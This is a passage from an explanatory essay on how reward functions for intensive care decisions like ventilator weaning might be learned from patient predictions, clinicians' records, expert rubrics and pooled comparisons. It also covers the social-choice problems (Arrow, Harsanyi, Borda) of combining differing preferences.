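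*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning. It used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to appear in health records, and a third added personal attitudes. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best reached an accuracy of 70.6%. As in the stroke example, that figure needs a baseline, because if 65% of people wanted resuscitation, predicting yes for everyone would be 65% accurate.

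Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, on 50 synthetic patients built from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. The researchers gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices and had it predict the rest. It was right 53% of the time after five examples, 64% after ten and about 70% after 28, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models may well do better, but an incapacitated patient can't supply the examples.

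One objection is that a prediction from age, sex and religion treats the patient as a typical member of a group. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the worry that this threatens autonomy, because the decision should follow from the patient's own values. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose to address this worry by training a language model on material by or about the individual. They cite a study outside medicine in which a model given interviews with people predicted their attitudes with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks.

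Nobody can fully check such a model on the patients it is meant for, because some die and those who recover may have been changed by the illness. Earp and colleagues reply that human surrogates can't be fully checked either, and that the fair test is to compare both on people who can still answer. That seems right, though it leaves open whether answers given in good health predict what someone would want on a ventilator. *Patient preference predictors revisited* also criticizes predictors for ignoring the setting, timing and relationships around a decision.

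The records used for training can also mislead. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often under-report what marginalised patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model that assumes patients without an order want resuscitation would mistake the effects of this mistrust for a preference.

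A personal model may also change the preferences it is supposed to learn. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores AI agents that help people plan their future care. Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* reports 86.7% agreement between the prototype and its users. But in about 12% of cases, the agent opposed a user's first choice and the user then adopted the agent's position. Choo, one of the researchers, warned against reading the agreement as success: "If a system supplies the words, it also shapes them."

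Families seem open to tools that predict a patient's preferences, as long as they keep control of the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but participants thought that surrogates, not the patient's predicted preference, should determine how decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care. The five who would not use a predictor said they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, which even an accurate prediction of the patient's choice would not have shown.

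Predicting whether a patient would accept resuscitation would not settle the invented choice either, because it doesn't show how many days on a ventilator they would accept for one more percentage point of survival. The questions Cheng and colleagues used come closer to measuring this because they are about trade-offs, but someone would have to ask the patient before the breathing tube goes in.

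## Can a reward be learned from clinicians?

Few patients describe their trade-offs before a breathing tube goes in, but hospitals keep detailed records of what doctors decided for them. If the doctors were roughly pursuing their patients' interests, those decisions contain information about how much each outcome mattered. Researchers can try to recover that information with inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain the decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead takes the reward as given and searches for the decisions that maximize it.

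### From decisions back to weights

One version, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, has five steps:

1. Researchers list what the reward may contain, such as ventilated days and reintubations.
2. The program guesses a weight for each item.
3. It estimates the return of every action in every state under those weights.
4. It calculates how probable the doctors' recorded decisions would be if doctors tended to choose actions with higher returns.
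5. It changes the weights slightly, favours changes that make the records more probable, and repeats steps 3 and 4 many times.

Step 4 uses nearly the same formula as a discrete choice experiment:

probability of an action = e^(α × its return) / (the sum of e^(α × return) over all the actions).

α measures how reliably doctors pick the better action. When α is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always choose the best action.

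Suppose doctors extubate today 70 of the 100 patients in the invented choice. With L as the penalty for a death and R for a reintubation, as before, the return from extubating today is higher by (164 − L − 8R)/100 per patient. A 70% rate requires α times that difference to be about 0.85. If α = 1, then L + 8R = 79, which fits L = 79 and R = 0 but also L = 0 and R of about 10. If α = 2, the sum rises to 122. If α = 0.5, it falls below zero, so deaths or reintubations would have to count as benefits.

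*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* calls the problem ill-posed because one set of decisions can be optimal for many rewards. For example, any behaviour is optimal if every reward is zero. Decisions for patients with different forecasts narrow the range of possible rewards, because each forecast gives a different equation for L and R. The Bayesian version also estimates how probable each set of weights is, which shows how uncertain the weights remain given the records.

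A larger problem is that the program uses its own forecasts in step 3 instead of the doctors'. A doctor with L = 100 and R = 5, for whom L + 8R is 140, might wait because they overestimate the deaths from extubating today, as the daughter did in the earlier example. A program with the correct forecast would then infer that the doctor's L + 8R is above 164. It would make the same kind of error if the doctor waited out of habit or because nobody was free to reintubate overnight.

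### An early attempt with weaning records

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to learn the seven constants in the 2017 weaning reward. They used 707 admissions of patients who received the sedative propofol, taken from the MIMIC-III database.

Yu and colleagues first tried to adjust the weights so that the program's policy would produce the same average amount of each item in the reward as the doctors' decisions had, but this method never converged. They say this was partly because lengths of stay and numbers of intubations also depended on bed shortages and individual doctors' habits. They then switched to the Bayesian version, which did converge. The weights had to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

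| What the constant governs | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| C₁: vital signs in range | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| C₂: abrupt changes in vital signs | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| C₃: coming off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| C₄: each further step off it | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| C₅: unmet oxygen and pressure criteria | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| C₆: each further step on the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C₇: going back on | 0.14 | 0.02 |

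A policy trained on the learned weights matched 53.9% of the doctors' combined decisions about ventilation and sedation in the test records, and a policy trained on equal weights matched 53.5%. Policies trained on three randomly chosen sets of weights matched only 14–24%, so the records can be used to rule out some rewards. But they provide little basis for choosing between equal weights and the learned weights, under which going back on the ventilator hardly counted.

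On ventilation decisions alone, the learned policy agreed with the doctors 99.7% of the time, but this figure overstates how well it did. The program made a decision every ten minutes, or 864 decisions for a patient ventilated for six days. A rule that always left ventilation unchanged would disagree with the doctors only at the step when the tube came out.

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors cared most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator. The second conclusion depends on the sign of one term in their reward formula. As printed, the formula adds C₆ for each further step on the ventilator, and C₆ couldn't be negative. Taken literally, this means that C₆, the largest learned weight, rewards keeping patients ventilated at more than twice the rate for keeping them off. That would describe doctors who were very cautious about weaning.

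The learned policy also matched sedation doses best for patients who had needed more than one intubation, whose care Yu and colleagues had labelled non-expert. The match was 63.4% for these patients, compared with 44.5% for patients who passed their breathing trials and needed only one intubation, whose care they had labelled expert.

If these weights reflect preferences, they are the preferences of many doctors at one American hospital between 2001 and 2012. Like the 2017 system, the study left deaths out of both the records and the reward, so the weights can't reflect any preference about death.

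### Keeping a reward close to practice

Records can also serve as a check on weights that people propose. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, accept a set of weights only if the policy trained on it passes two tests:

- **Consistency.** Under the proposed weights, the policy's estimated return must be close to the return from the doctors' own decisions.
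- **Evaluability.** The records must allow a reasonably confident estimate of the policy's return, so the lower end of its margin of error can't be too far below the estimate.

If the weights fail, the method searches for the nearest weights that pass.

Prasad and colleagues applied this to 6,883 admissions of ventilated patients who left hospital alive. Every hour, the program chose whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator. The reward had three penalties, for ventilation beyond 48 hours, for reintubation, and for abnormal measurements while off the ventilator. The table lists their weights in that order. A negative weight rewards the item instead of penalising it.

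| Proposed weights | Adjusted weights | Effective sample size, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 2.0, 13.3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 | 24.6, 32.7 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 | 113.1, 119.1 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 | 79.9, 95.6 |

In the first row, the initial reward penalises only time on the ventilator, so leaving the tube in beyond 48 hours never increases the reward, however weak the patient. Few doctors had removed tubes on that basis, so the 3,883 test admissions gave an effective sample size of only two. The adjusted reward adds small penalties for reintubation and instability, and the effective sample size rises to 13, which is still tiny.

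How the reward counts a reintubation is a further choice that the weights don't show. As printed, the penalty applies to every hour off the ventilator that comes before a later reintubation. A patient who breathes alone for 40 hours before reintubation therefore receives a total penalty about ten times as large, after discounting, as one who is reintubated within the first hour, even though many patients would prefer the 40 hours.

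The adjustment may correct a bad reward or preserve the doctors' bias, depending on why the proposed policy differed from practice. Prasad and colleagues argue that when a reward leads to very unusual treatment, its designer more likely forgot something than intended the difference. That is surely right for the first row.

They also tested the method on simulated HIV patients, where they knew the true reward. Starting from equal weights, the method moved the weight on the amount of virus from −0.33 to −0.11 (true value −0.1) and the weight on immune cells from 0.33 to 0.57 (true value 0.5). But the simulated doctor had learned from the true reward, so matching the doctor's decisions more closely also brought the weights closer to their true values. That may not happen in a real weaning unit, where people disagree about whether current practice is right.

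The ventilator results give some reason for doubt. The weights that passed both tests clustered around a heavy penalty for instability after extubation, which favours slow weaning. Prasad and colleagues say the cluster may reflect doctors' bias towards caution. If a unit tried to correct its own excessive caution by proposing a heavier penalty for long ventilation, the method would move that penalty back towards a value that fits the habits the unit wants to change.

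Passing the tests doesn't make weights sensible either. Nobody would have proposed giving a few points for ventilation beyond 48 hours, as the adjusted reward in the second row does, or for reintubation, as the one in the third row does.

The consistency test also compares the returns of policies rather than the treatments they choose. If L + 8R is 164, extubating today and waiting score the same in the invented choice, so a policy of always extubating today would pass even if the doctors always waited. The thresholds were loose too. With the setting used for ventilation, a policy could pass with a return from about half to ten times the doctors'.

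The evaluability test is better justified because it is about evidence. A patient might reasonably accept a higher risk of death to speak sooner. If few doctors have treated anyone that way, the records can't show how it would turn out, and a team should know that before relying on the policy. But this is a reason to run a trial or proceed slowly, not to change the patient's weights.

*Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for removing poor decisions from intensive care records. It infers a reward from the records, discards courses of treatment that depart far from what most clinicians did, and infers the reward again from the rest. The benefit varied by disease, and the method affected some demographic groups differently from others. It can remove one doctor's mistakes, but if most doctors wait too long to treat, it will discard the decisions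 of the few who acted sooner.

### Weights for each patient

Luckett, Laber and Kosorok (2017), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, try to estimate patients' preferences rather than doctors'. They assume that clinicians aim for the best balance of outcomes for each patient and sometimes achieve it.

With two treatments and two outcomes, the patient's score is w × (first outcome) + (1 − w) × (second outcome). For every possible w, the method predicts which treatment would have been better for each patient and checks how often clinicians chose it. It then picks the w, and the rate at which clinicians choose the better treatment, that together make the recorded choices most probable. w can depend on characteristics such as age, so that preferences can differ between patients.

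In simulations where the assumption was true, the method worked. With 500 patients and clinicians who chose correctly 80% of the time, it estimated a true weight of 0.25 as 0.24 on average, with little variation. With 100 patients and clinicians who chose correctly 60% of the time, the average estimate was 0.29, but individual estimates varied widely.

Luckett and colleagues then analyzed records of people with bipolar disorder. Antidepressants may relieve their depression but can trigger mania. The simplest model gave depression 11.5% of the weight and mania the rest, and estimated that clinicians had chosen the better treatment for 40% of patients.

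A coin toss would have been right half the time, and the estimation method picks the weight at which the clinicians' success rate is furthest from 50% in either direction. The estimated weight was therefore the one at which they most consistently chose the treatment that was worse under the model. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that they were roughly serving each patient's preferences.

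The weights also depended heavily on the details of the model. When the two outcomes were depression and side effects, depression got 80% of the weight in one version, 3% in another and an average of 24% in a third. Each version's policy appeared to improve on usual care, by 5.6% to 9.3%, but each improvement was measured with that version's own weights.

In the version for depression and mania that let w vary, the published coefficients give depression less than a fifth of the weight for a typical patient with no history of substance abuse and more than 99% for one with that history. It seems likelier that clinicians misjudged how well the drugs would work, or knew something about these patients that the model didn't include, than that the two groups have opposite priorities.

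Even if the assumption holds, the method recovers what clinicians did for patients with the same recorded characteristics. So it gives two patients of the same age and history the same weights, even when one dreads mania and the other dreads depression.

### Learning from discharge summaries

Doctors also describe how a patient's treatment went. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, from April 2026, uses these descriptions to learn a reward for giving fluids and vasopressors. A language model read the discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive care stays and scored each stay from 1 to 5:

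- 1: death after a sudden decline that treatment might have changed;
- 2: death after a long or unavoidable decline;
- 3: survival with severe lasting damage, or close to death;
- 4: survival with partial recovery;
- 5: survival with good recovery.

The researchers then formed pairs of stays with different scores and trained a reward so that the stay with the higher score usually received the higher total. Pairs counted more if the scores were far apart and the summaries contained a lot of information about sepsis treatment.

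The learned reward captured more than survival. It correlated more strongly than a survival-only reward with where patients went after hospital (0.59 compared with 0.41), and slightly less strongly with survival (0.57 compared with 0.64). Patients whose care was closer to the learned policy also had more days without organ support, but, as with VentPilot, they may have been easier to treat.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries using the same scale. They agreed with the language model about as closely as they agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.92). This is good evidence that the model applied the scale as clinicians would, but the researchers wrote the scale. The doctors who wrote the summaries recorded what happened, and nobody asked them which of two stays was better.

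Patients would disagree about some of the scale's rankings. Every death scores below every survival, so permanent dependence on a ventilator, which the instructions list under 3, ranks above any death. Two-thirds of the patients in Rubin's survey thought such dependence was no better than death. The scale also ranks a long decline above a sudden one, whereas most of Rubin's patients would have given up a year of life to avoid dying after three weeks on a ventilator. The order makes some sense as a measure of how well doctors treated sepsis, because a sudden death may point to a missed opportunity, but it makes less sense as a statement of what patients want.

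### Judging answers instead of treating patients

A doctor too busy to explain something properly may still know what a good explanation would contain, so asking doctors for their standards could give a better reward than copying their actions. The largest collection of such standards is for language models that answer medical questions.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging a language model's replies, typically 11 per conversation. Another language model checks which criteria a reply meets and adds up their points. A developer could use the total as a reward.

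A reply can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, so the total raises the same questions as any weighted sum. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, limits this by giving no credit to a reply that falls below a threshold of 10.

To check the automated marking, physicians also marked replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement was a yes or no on whether a reply met a criterion, and usually two physicians judged each case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's own analysis found that physicians agreed 55–75% of the time.

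Even the more favourable figure shows only modest agreement. Physicians answered yes in 77% of all judgements, so two physicians answering yes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Actual pairs agreed about 78% of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.38.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict or lenient physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad replies and disagreed about borderline ones.

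This doesn't show that physicians share the same values. A physician who always favours comfort and one who always favours survival could say yes equally often, but to different replies. Their disagreement would then be part of the 81.8%, where the data can't separate it from careless mistakes.

Better questions might remove some of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling every gap would still leave most of it.

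OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and physicians score it in several stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

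The model may have written better answers. But the gap also means that doctors' answers often don't meet the criteria that doctors set, so a reward inferred from the answers would differ from one built on the criteria. The criteria seem like the better source if the doctors forgot things, but the worse one if they left things out because a real patient would find a complete answer overwhelming. Either way, the criteria come from doctors, and a patient might add others.

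### Deaths that follow a decision

Learning from intensive care records is also difficult because many patients die after someone decides to limit treatment. Doctors may withhold a treatment, which means not starting or not increasing it, or withdraw one the patient is already receiving. This difficulty affects ordinary reinforcement learning as well.

The share of deaths that follow a decision to limit treatment varies widely, but it was more than a third in each of three studies. The review *End of Life in Intensive Care Unit* cites an older international study of 282 units, where the share was 36.2% of hospital deaths. *Withholding or withdrawal of treatment under French rules* covered 43 units and found that 584 of 1,132 deaths in intensive care (52%) followed such a decision. The figures in *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units* work out to 816 of 941 hospital deaths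 (87%). The studies cover different years, countries and kinds of patient.

In the French units, 95% of patients whose treatment doctors withdrew died in intensive care, half of them within about a day. When a patient dies soon after a doctor turns off the ventilator, a program that is penalized 100 points for each death lowers its estimate of the value of stopping ventilation.

Suppose doctors extubate 90 patients who they hope will recover, and five die. They extubate another ten so that these patients can die without the tube, and all ten do. If the program can't tell the two groups apart, it estimates the risk of death after extubation at 15% instead of 5.6%. The options in the invented choice differ by only one percentage point, so an error of this size could easily change which one the program recommends.

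Withheld treatment is harder to spot. If a patient comes off the ventilator, struggles to breathe and refuses to have the tube put back, the record shows an extubation, no reintubation and a death, though the patient may have received exactly the care they wanted.

Inverse reinforcement learning makes a different error with the same records. When doctors stop ventilating a patient at the patient's request, the method estimates that the doctors put a low penalty on death. If the records also include patients who wanted every possible treatment, the estimated penalty falls between the values that would fit each group and may describe neither.

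In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) count deaths as failures. Their program learns limits on treatment from doctors' records, such as avoiding very high drug doses or sudden changes in dose. They define the best policy as the one with the lowest mortality and write that higher mortality is "often attributed to suboptimal medical decisions". To test a policy, they take equal numbers of patients who lived and died, find the half whose care was closest to the policy's advice, and count the survivors. Any patient in that half who died after declining further treatment therefore counts against the policy.

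A decision to limit treatment also doesn't always reflect the patient's wishes. In the German study, 12.9% of the patients whose treatment was limited could make decisions for themselves, and 28.6% had an advance directive. For many of the others, relatives and doctors had to judge what to do. If a doctor stops treatment because of an overly pessimistic forecast, the patient's death appears to confirm the forecast, and a program trained on the record learns the same pessimism.

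Researchers have mostly dealt with this by excluding patients. Yu et al. and Prasad et al. excluded everyone who died. Excluding only patients with treatment limits keeps more evidence, but those patients tend to have been doing badly, so intensive treatment looks more successful among the rest. Excluding only those who died after a limit creates another distortion, because 17% of the French patients with limits left hospital alive and would stay in the data.

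It would help to record what was decided, when, by whom and why. Some of this is already feasible. *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* covered 8,907 patients in Singapore and counted resuscitation orders, withheld ventilation and withdrawn ventilation separately. Doctors withdrew invasive ventilation from 495 of them. If the reasons were also recorded, a reward could treat a death after a patient's own refusal differently from a death after a failed extubation, but someone would still have to decide how many points each should lose.

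## Whose preferences should count, and can they be combined?

Even if a team had a complete record of what patients, relatives and doctors wanted, it would still have many sets of weights and only one program to train. The simplest way to combine the weights is to average them.

### An average that suits half the patients

In the hypothetical choice, with a reward based on ventilator-free days, waiting is better only if a death scores below −136. Suppose half the patients would score a death at −20 and the other half at −300. The mean is −160, so a program trained on the mean waits for everyone.

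If a death scores d, extubating today gains 1.36 + 0.01d days per patient compared with waiting.

| Score for a death | Gain from extubating today, days per patient |
|---|---|
| −20 (half the patients) | 1.16 |
| −300 (the other half) | −1.64 |
| −160 (the mean) | −0.24 |

The first half lose 1.16 days each by their own scoring. If the team asked each patient and acted on the answer, nobody would lose anything. The harm comes from applying one weight to everyone, since patients who disagree could still each get the treatment they prefer.

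The mean also lets a few strong views outweigh many mild ones. The program would still wait for everyone if 58% of patients scored a death at −20. If 99 patients in 100 chose −20 and the last chose −12,000, the mean would be about −140, and that one patient would decide for the rest. A median would prevent this, but if 51% of patients chose −20, the median would be −20 whatever the other 49% chose.

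### Three rankings that form a circle

Averaging requires numbers, but people at a bedside often only rank the options. Suppose the team adds a third option, a tracheostomy. It requires an operation, but it frees the mouth, and some patients can then speak using a valve.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Extubate today | Wait | Tracheostomy |
| Patient | Tracheostomy | Extubate today | Wait |
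| Daughter | Wait | Tracheostomy | Extubate today |

The doctor sees no need for surgery on a patient who may soon breathe on his own. The patient wants the tube out of his mouth and dreads having it put back. His daughter is most afraid that the tube will be removed too early.

If they vote on two options at a time, extubating today beats waiting, waiting beats a tracheostomy, and a tracheostomy beats extubating today, each by two votes to one. Whatever the team does, two of the three people would prefer a different option. No reward can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to give each option a higher number than the one it beats, and extubating today would then need a higher number than itself.

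The order of the votes then decides the treatment. If the team first votes between extubating today and waiting, then between the winner and a tracheostomy, the patient gets a tracheostomy. If the first vote is between waiting and a tracheostomy, the team extubates today. If the first vote is between a tracheostomy and extubating today, the team waits.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other ways of combining rankings have problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that one might want a rule to meet:

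- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a group ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place C. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

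By Arrow's theorem, no general rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The doctor, patient and daughter may still be able to reach a sensible decision, because they may have good reason to give up at least one condition.

They also may not need a rule that works for every combination of rankings. With only two options, as in the original invented choice, majority voting meets all the conditions. It also works for an odd number of people who judge the options along a single scale. If the only question were which day to extubate, and each person liked a day less the further it was from their favourite, majority voting would choose the middle person's favourite. A tracheostomy breaks this pattern because it raises a separate question about surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people's preferences towards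 a single scale, which is a reason to hold a family meeting before anyone takes a position.

Independence is the most disputed condition. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls it unjustifiably strong and argues that modifying it suitably removes the impossibility. The Borda count violates independence by giving each option points for its place on each person's list. With two points for first place and one for second, all three options at this bedside tie at three points, so the team still has no decision.

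Arrow's rules also use no information about how strongly people feel. If the patient only slightly minds waiting and his daughter is terrified of extubation today, most people would want to know that before deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen took the theorem to show that good collective decisions need more than rankings. Arrow had left out strength of preference because he doubted that it made sense to add one person's utility to another's.

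### Adding one person's utility to another's

The economist John Harsanyi thought it made sense to combine people's preferences, and in the 1950s he proved a theorem that seems to support him. Greaves sets out the theorem's three assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and that the overall ranking does too. The third is that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, and that one is better overall if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Under these assumptions, the overall score must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

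Suppose two patients' utilities run from 0 to 1, and a coin toss decides which patient gets 1 and which gets 0. Each has an expected utility of 0.5, so a certain 0.5 for both is as good for each of them and must be as good overall. Under expected utility, the overall score of the coin toss must also be the average of the scores of its two possible results. Only a weighted sum of the patients' utilities, plus perhaps a constant, meets both requirements for every such gamble. Multiplying the utilities instead would score the certain result at 0.25 and the coin toss at 0, though neither patient has reason to prefer one to the other.

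People who care about equality may still prefer the certain result, because the coin toss always leaves one patient with nothing. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality matters in itself has a principled reason to reject the third assumption.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. A person's utility scale has no natural unit, so it can't show whether a ventilated day is worse for one patient than for another. In the averaging example, the mean of −160 treats a ventilated day as equally bad for everyone. If we instead treat a death as equally bad for everyone, a ventilated day is 1/20 as bad as a death for the first half of the patients and 1/300 as bad for the second half. The average is 1/37.5, so a death scores −37.5 and the program extubates everyone today. Both averages fit the theorem and use the same answers from patients.

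In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), Greaves reports a similar objection from Sen, that the weights can't be determined independently of the utility functions they multiply. Greaves accepts that the theorem supports only a weighted sum, but defends Harsanyi against the separate charge that utilities derived from attitudes to gambles may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" probably had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory gave it one. Even if that is right, a team still has to choose the weights.

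One proposal is to ask people to compare being different patients. They might be asked whether they would rather be the first patient, with that patient's values, and wait two more days, or the second patient, with the second patient's values, and be extubated today. People may answer differently, so somebody has to combine their answers, and Greaves and Lederman (2017) show in *Aggregating extended preferences* that this runs into a problem related to Arrow's theorem. They recommend using rules that violate the theorem's independence condition.

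Pitis points out that Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. The doctor and daughter discussed earlier had the same weights but different forecasts, so they don't meet this condition. People could also agree on a treatment only because their mistakes cancel out. Greaves cites the view that people have authority over their tastes but not over the facts, which suggests settling the forecast before combining people's weights.

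Pitis found a problem in combining goals that have different discount factors. The same problem can arise between people even when they agree on the forecast, for example if a patient thinks mostly about tomorrow and his daughter thinks mostly about next year.

### What a program learns from pooled comparisons

Developers can avoid writing down weights by asking people to choose between pairs of options, then training a reward model, a program that scores each option so that the scores predict those choices. This is a standard way to train language models, usually with the formula from the discrete choice experiments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined what happens when the choices depend on hidden context, their term for something the data leave out, such as who made each choice.

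With enough data and no restriction on the scores, the reward model provably ranks options by Borda count, which here is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to another one in the set. For example, a company might train a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot would learn to mention the grant less, which would benefit most users slightly but greatly harm the students who need it.

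Medical data could produce the same result. Suppose 55% of raters score a death at −20 and 45% at −300, and each reliably picks the option their own score favours. Extubating today wins 55% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. But the mean score across raters is −146, which favours waiting. The pooled comparisons show how many people prefer each option but not how much anyone would lose.

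With three options, the Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer extubating today, then waiting, then a tracheostomy. The other 40% prefer waiting, then a tracheostomy, then extubating today. Waiting gets the highest Borda count, even though most raters prefer extubating today.

| | Preferred to extubating today | Preferred to waiting | Preferred to a tracheostomy | Average |
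|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extubate today | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wait | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Tracheostomy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Waiting gets the highest reward, although most raters would rather extubate today. Extubating today would have come first if the data had not included tracheostomy. Including an option that no rater puts first has reversed the order of the other two, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

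*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that divide them. That is defensible here, since nobody ranks waiting last. But many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice and discard the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority votes they win. Extubating today wins both of its votes, so it now comes first and the chosen treatment changes.

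Near-duplicate options can also change which option leads. If the first group made up 70% of the raters, extubating today would lead waiting by 70% to 65%. But if the data listed two surgical techniques for a tracheostomy as separate options, waiting would have another option it easily beats, and would lead by 77% to 70%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk with language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer.

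Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters who understand the method also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% in the table pretended to prefer a tracheostomy to waiting, the average for waiting would fall to 40%, and extubating today would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that an unrecorded factor, perhaps a difference between raters, is affecting the choices. They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without using any record of which standard each rater had applied.

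A warning isn't enough to guide a whole course of treatment. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that each group needs its own complete and coherent reward or policy when decisions come in sequence. One patient might want early extubation because he would accept reintubation if it failed. Another might refuse reintubation, so she might want to wait until she was stronger. A program that mixed their preferences could extubate early and then withhold reintubation if the patient needed it, which neither of them wants.

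Raters sometimes can't say which option is better, and developers commonly discard those answers, which also loses information. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters mark two options as incomparable, treat that answer as a sign that goals conflict, and infer several rewards instead of one. Someone has to specify the number of goals in advance, and the method doesn't determine how to trade them off.

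### Not everyone at the bedside has a vote

The cycle arose because the doctor, the patient and the daughter had one equal vote each. Law and medical ethics give them different roles.

In Britain, the United States and many other countries, an adult who can understand and weigh a decision and communicate a choice may refuse any treatment, including a ventilator, even if everyone else disagrees. A patient who cannot speak but can still decide, and can nod or point to communicate, may still have this right, which is called informed refusal. In Arrow's terms, a patient with this right is close to a dictator, but the condition against dictators makes little sense for decisions about someone's own body.

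Rankings alone can't show when one person should prevail. Suppose the father and daughter disagree about his breathing tube and also about whether she should take unpaid leave. He should normally prevail on the tube, and she should prevail on her leave. A rule based only on the pattern of preferences would have to favour the same person both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea behind such rules welfarism, and objects that they can't distinguish between taking from the rich to give to the poor and doing the reverse.

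Patients can refuse treatment, but they usually can't insist on it. If the doctor has sound medical reasons to rule out a tracheostomy, two options remain, and the patient prefers extubation today, so no vote is needed. Nor is one needed if a tracheostomy is medically reasonable, because the team should then normally follow his first choice.

If the patient can't decide, the daughter's own ranking still doesn't count as a vote. Under substituted judgement, she gives evidence about what her father would choose. She might say that she would wait, but that he would hate having a tube in his mouth. When nobody knows what he would want, the usual standard is his best interests. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies this standard to all adults who can't decide, but requires decision-makers to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Doctors consult relatives,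 who have no power to decide unless the patient or a court has appointed them. Many American states let a surrogate decide, based first on what the patient would have wanted.

These roles fit Harsanyi's theorem better than they may seem to. Pitis points out that the weights in the sum must stay the same in every state, so a daughter's preferences can't start to count when her father loses consciousness. Substituted judgement meets this requirement because her own preferences have no weight before or after, although her knowledge of him becomes much more important.

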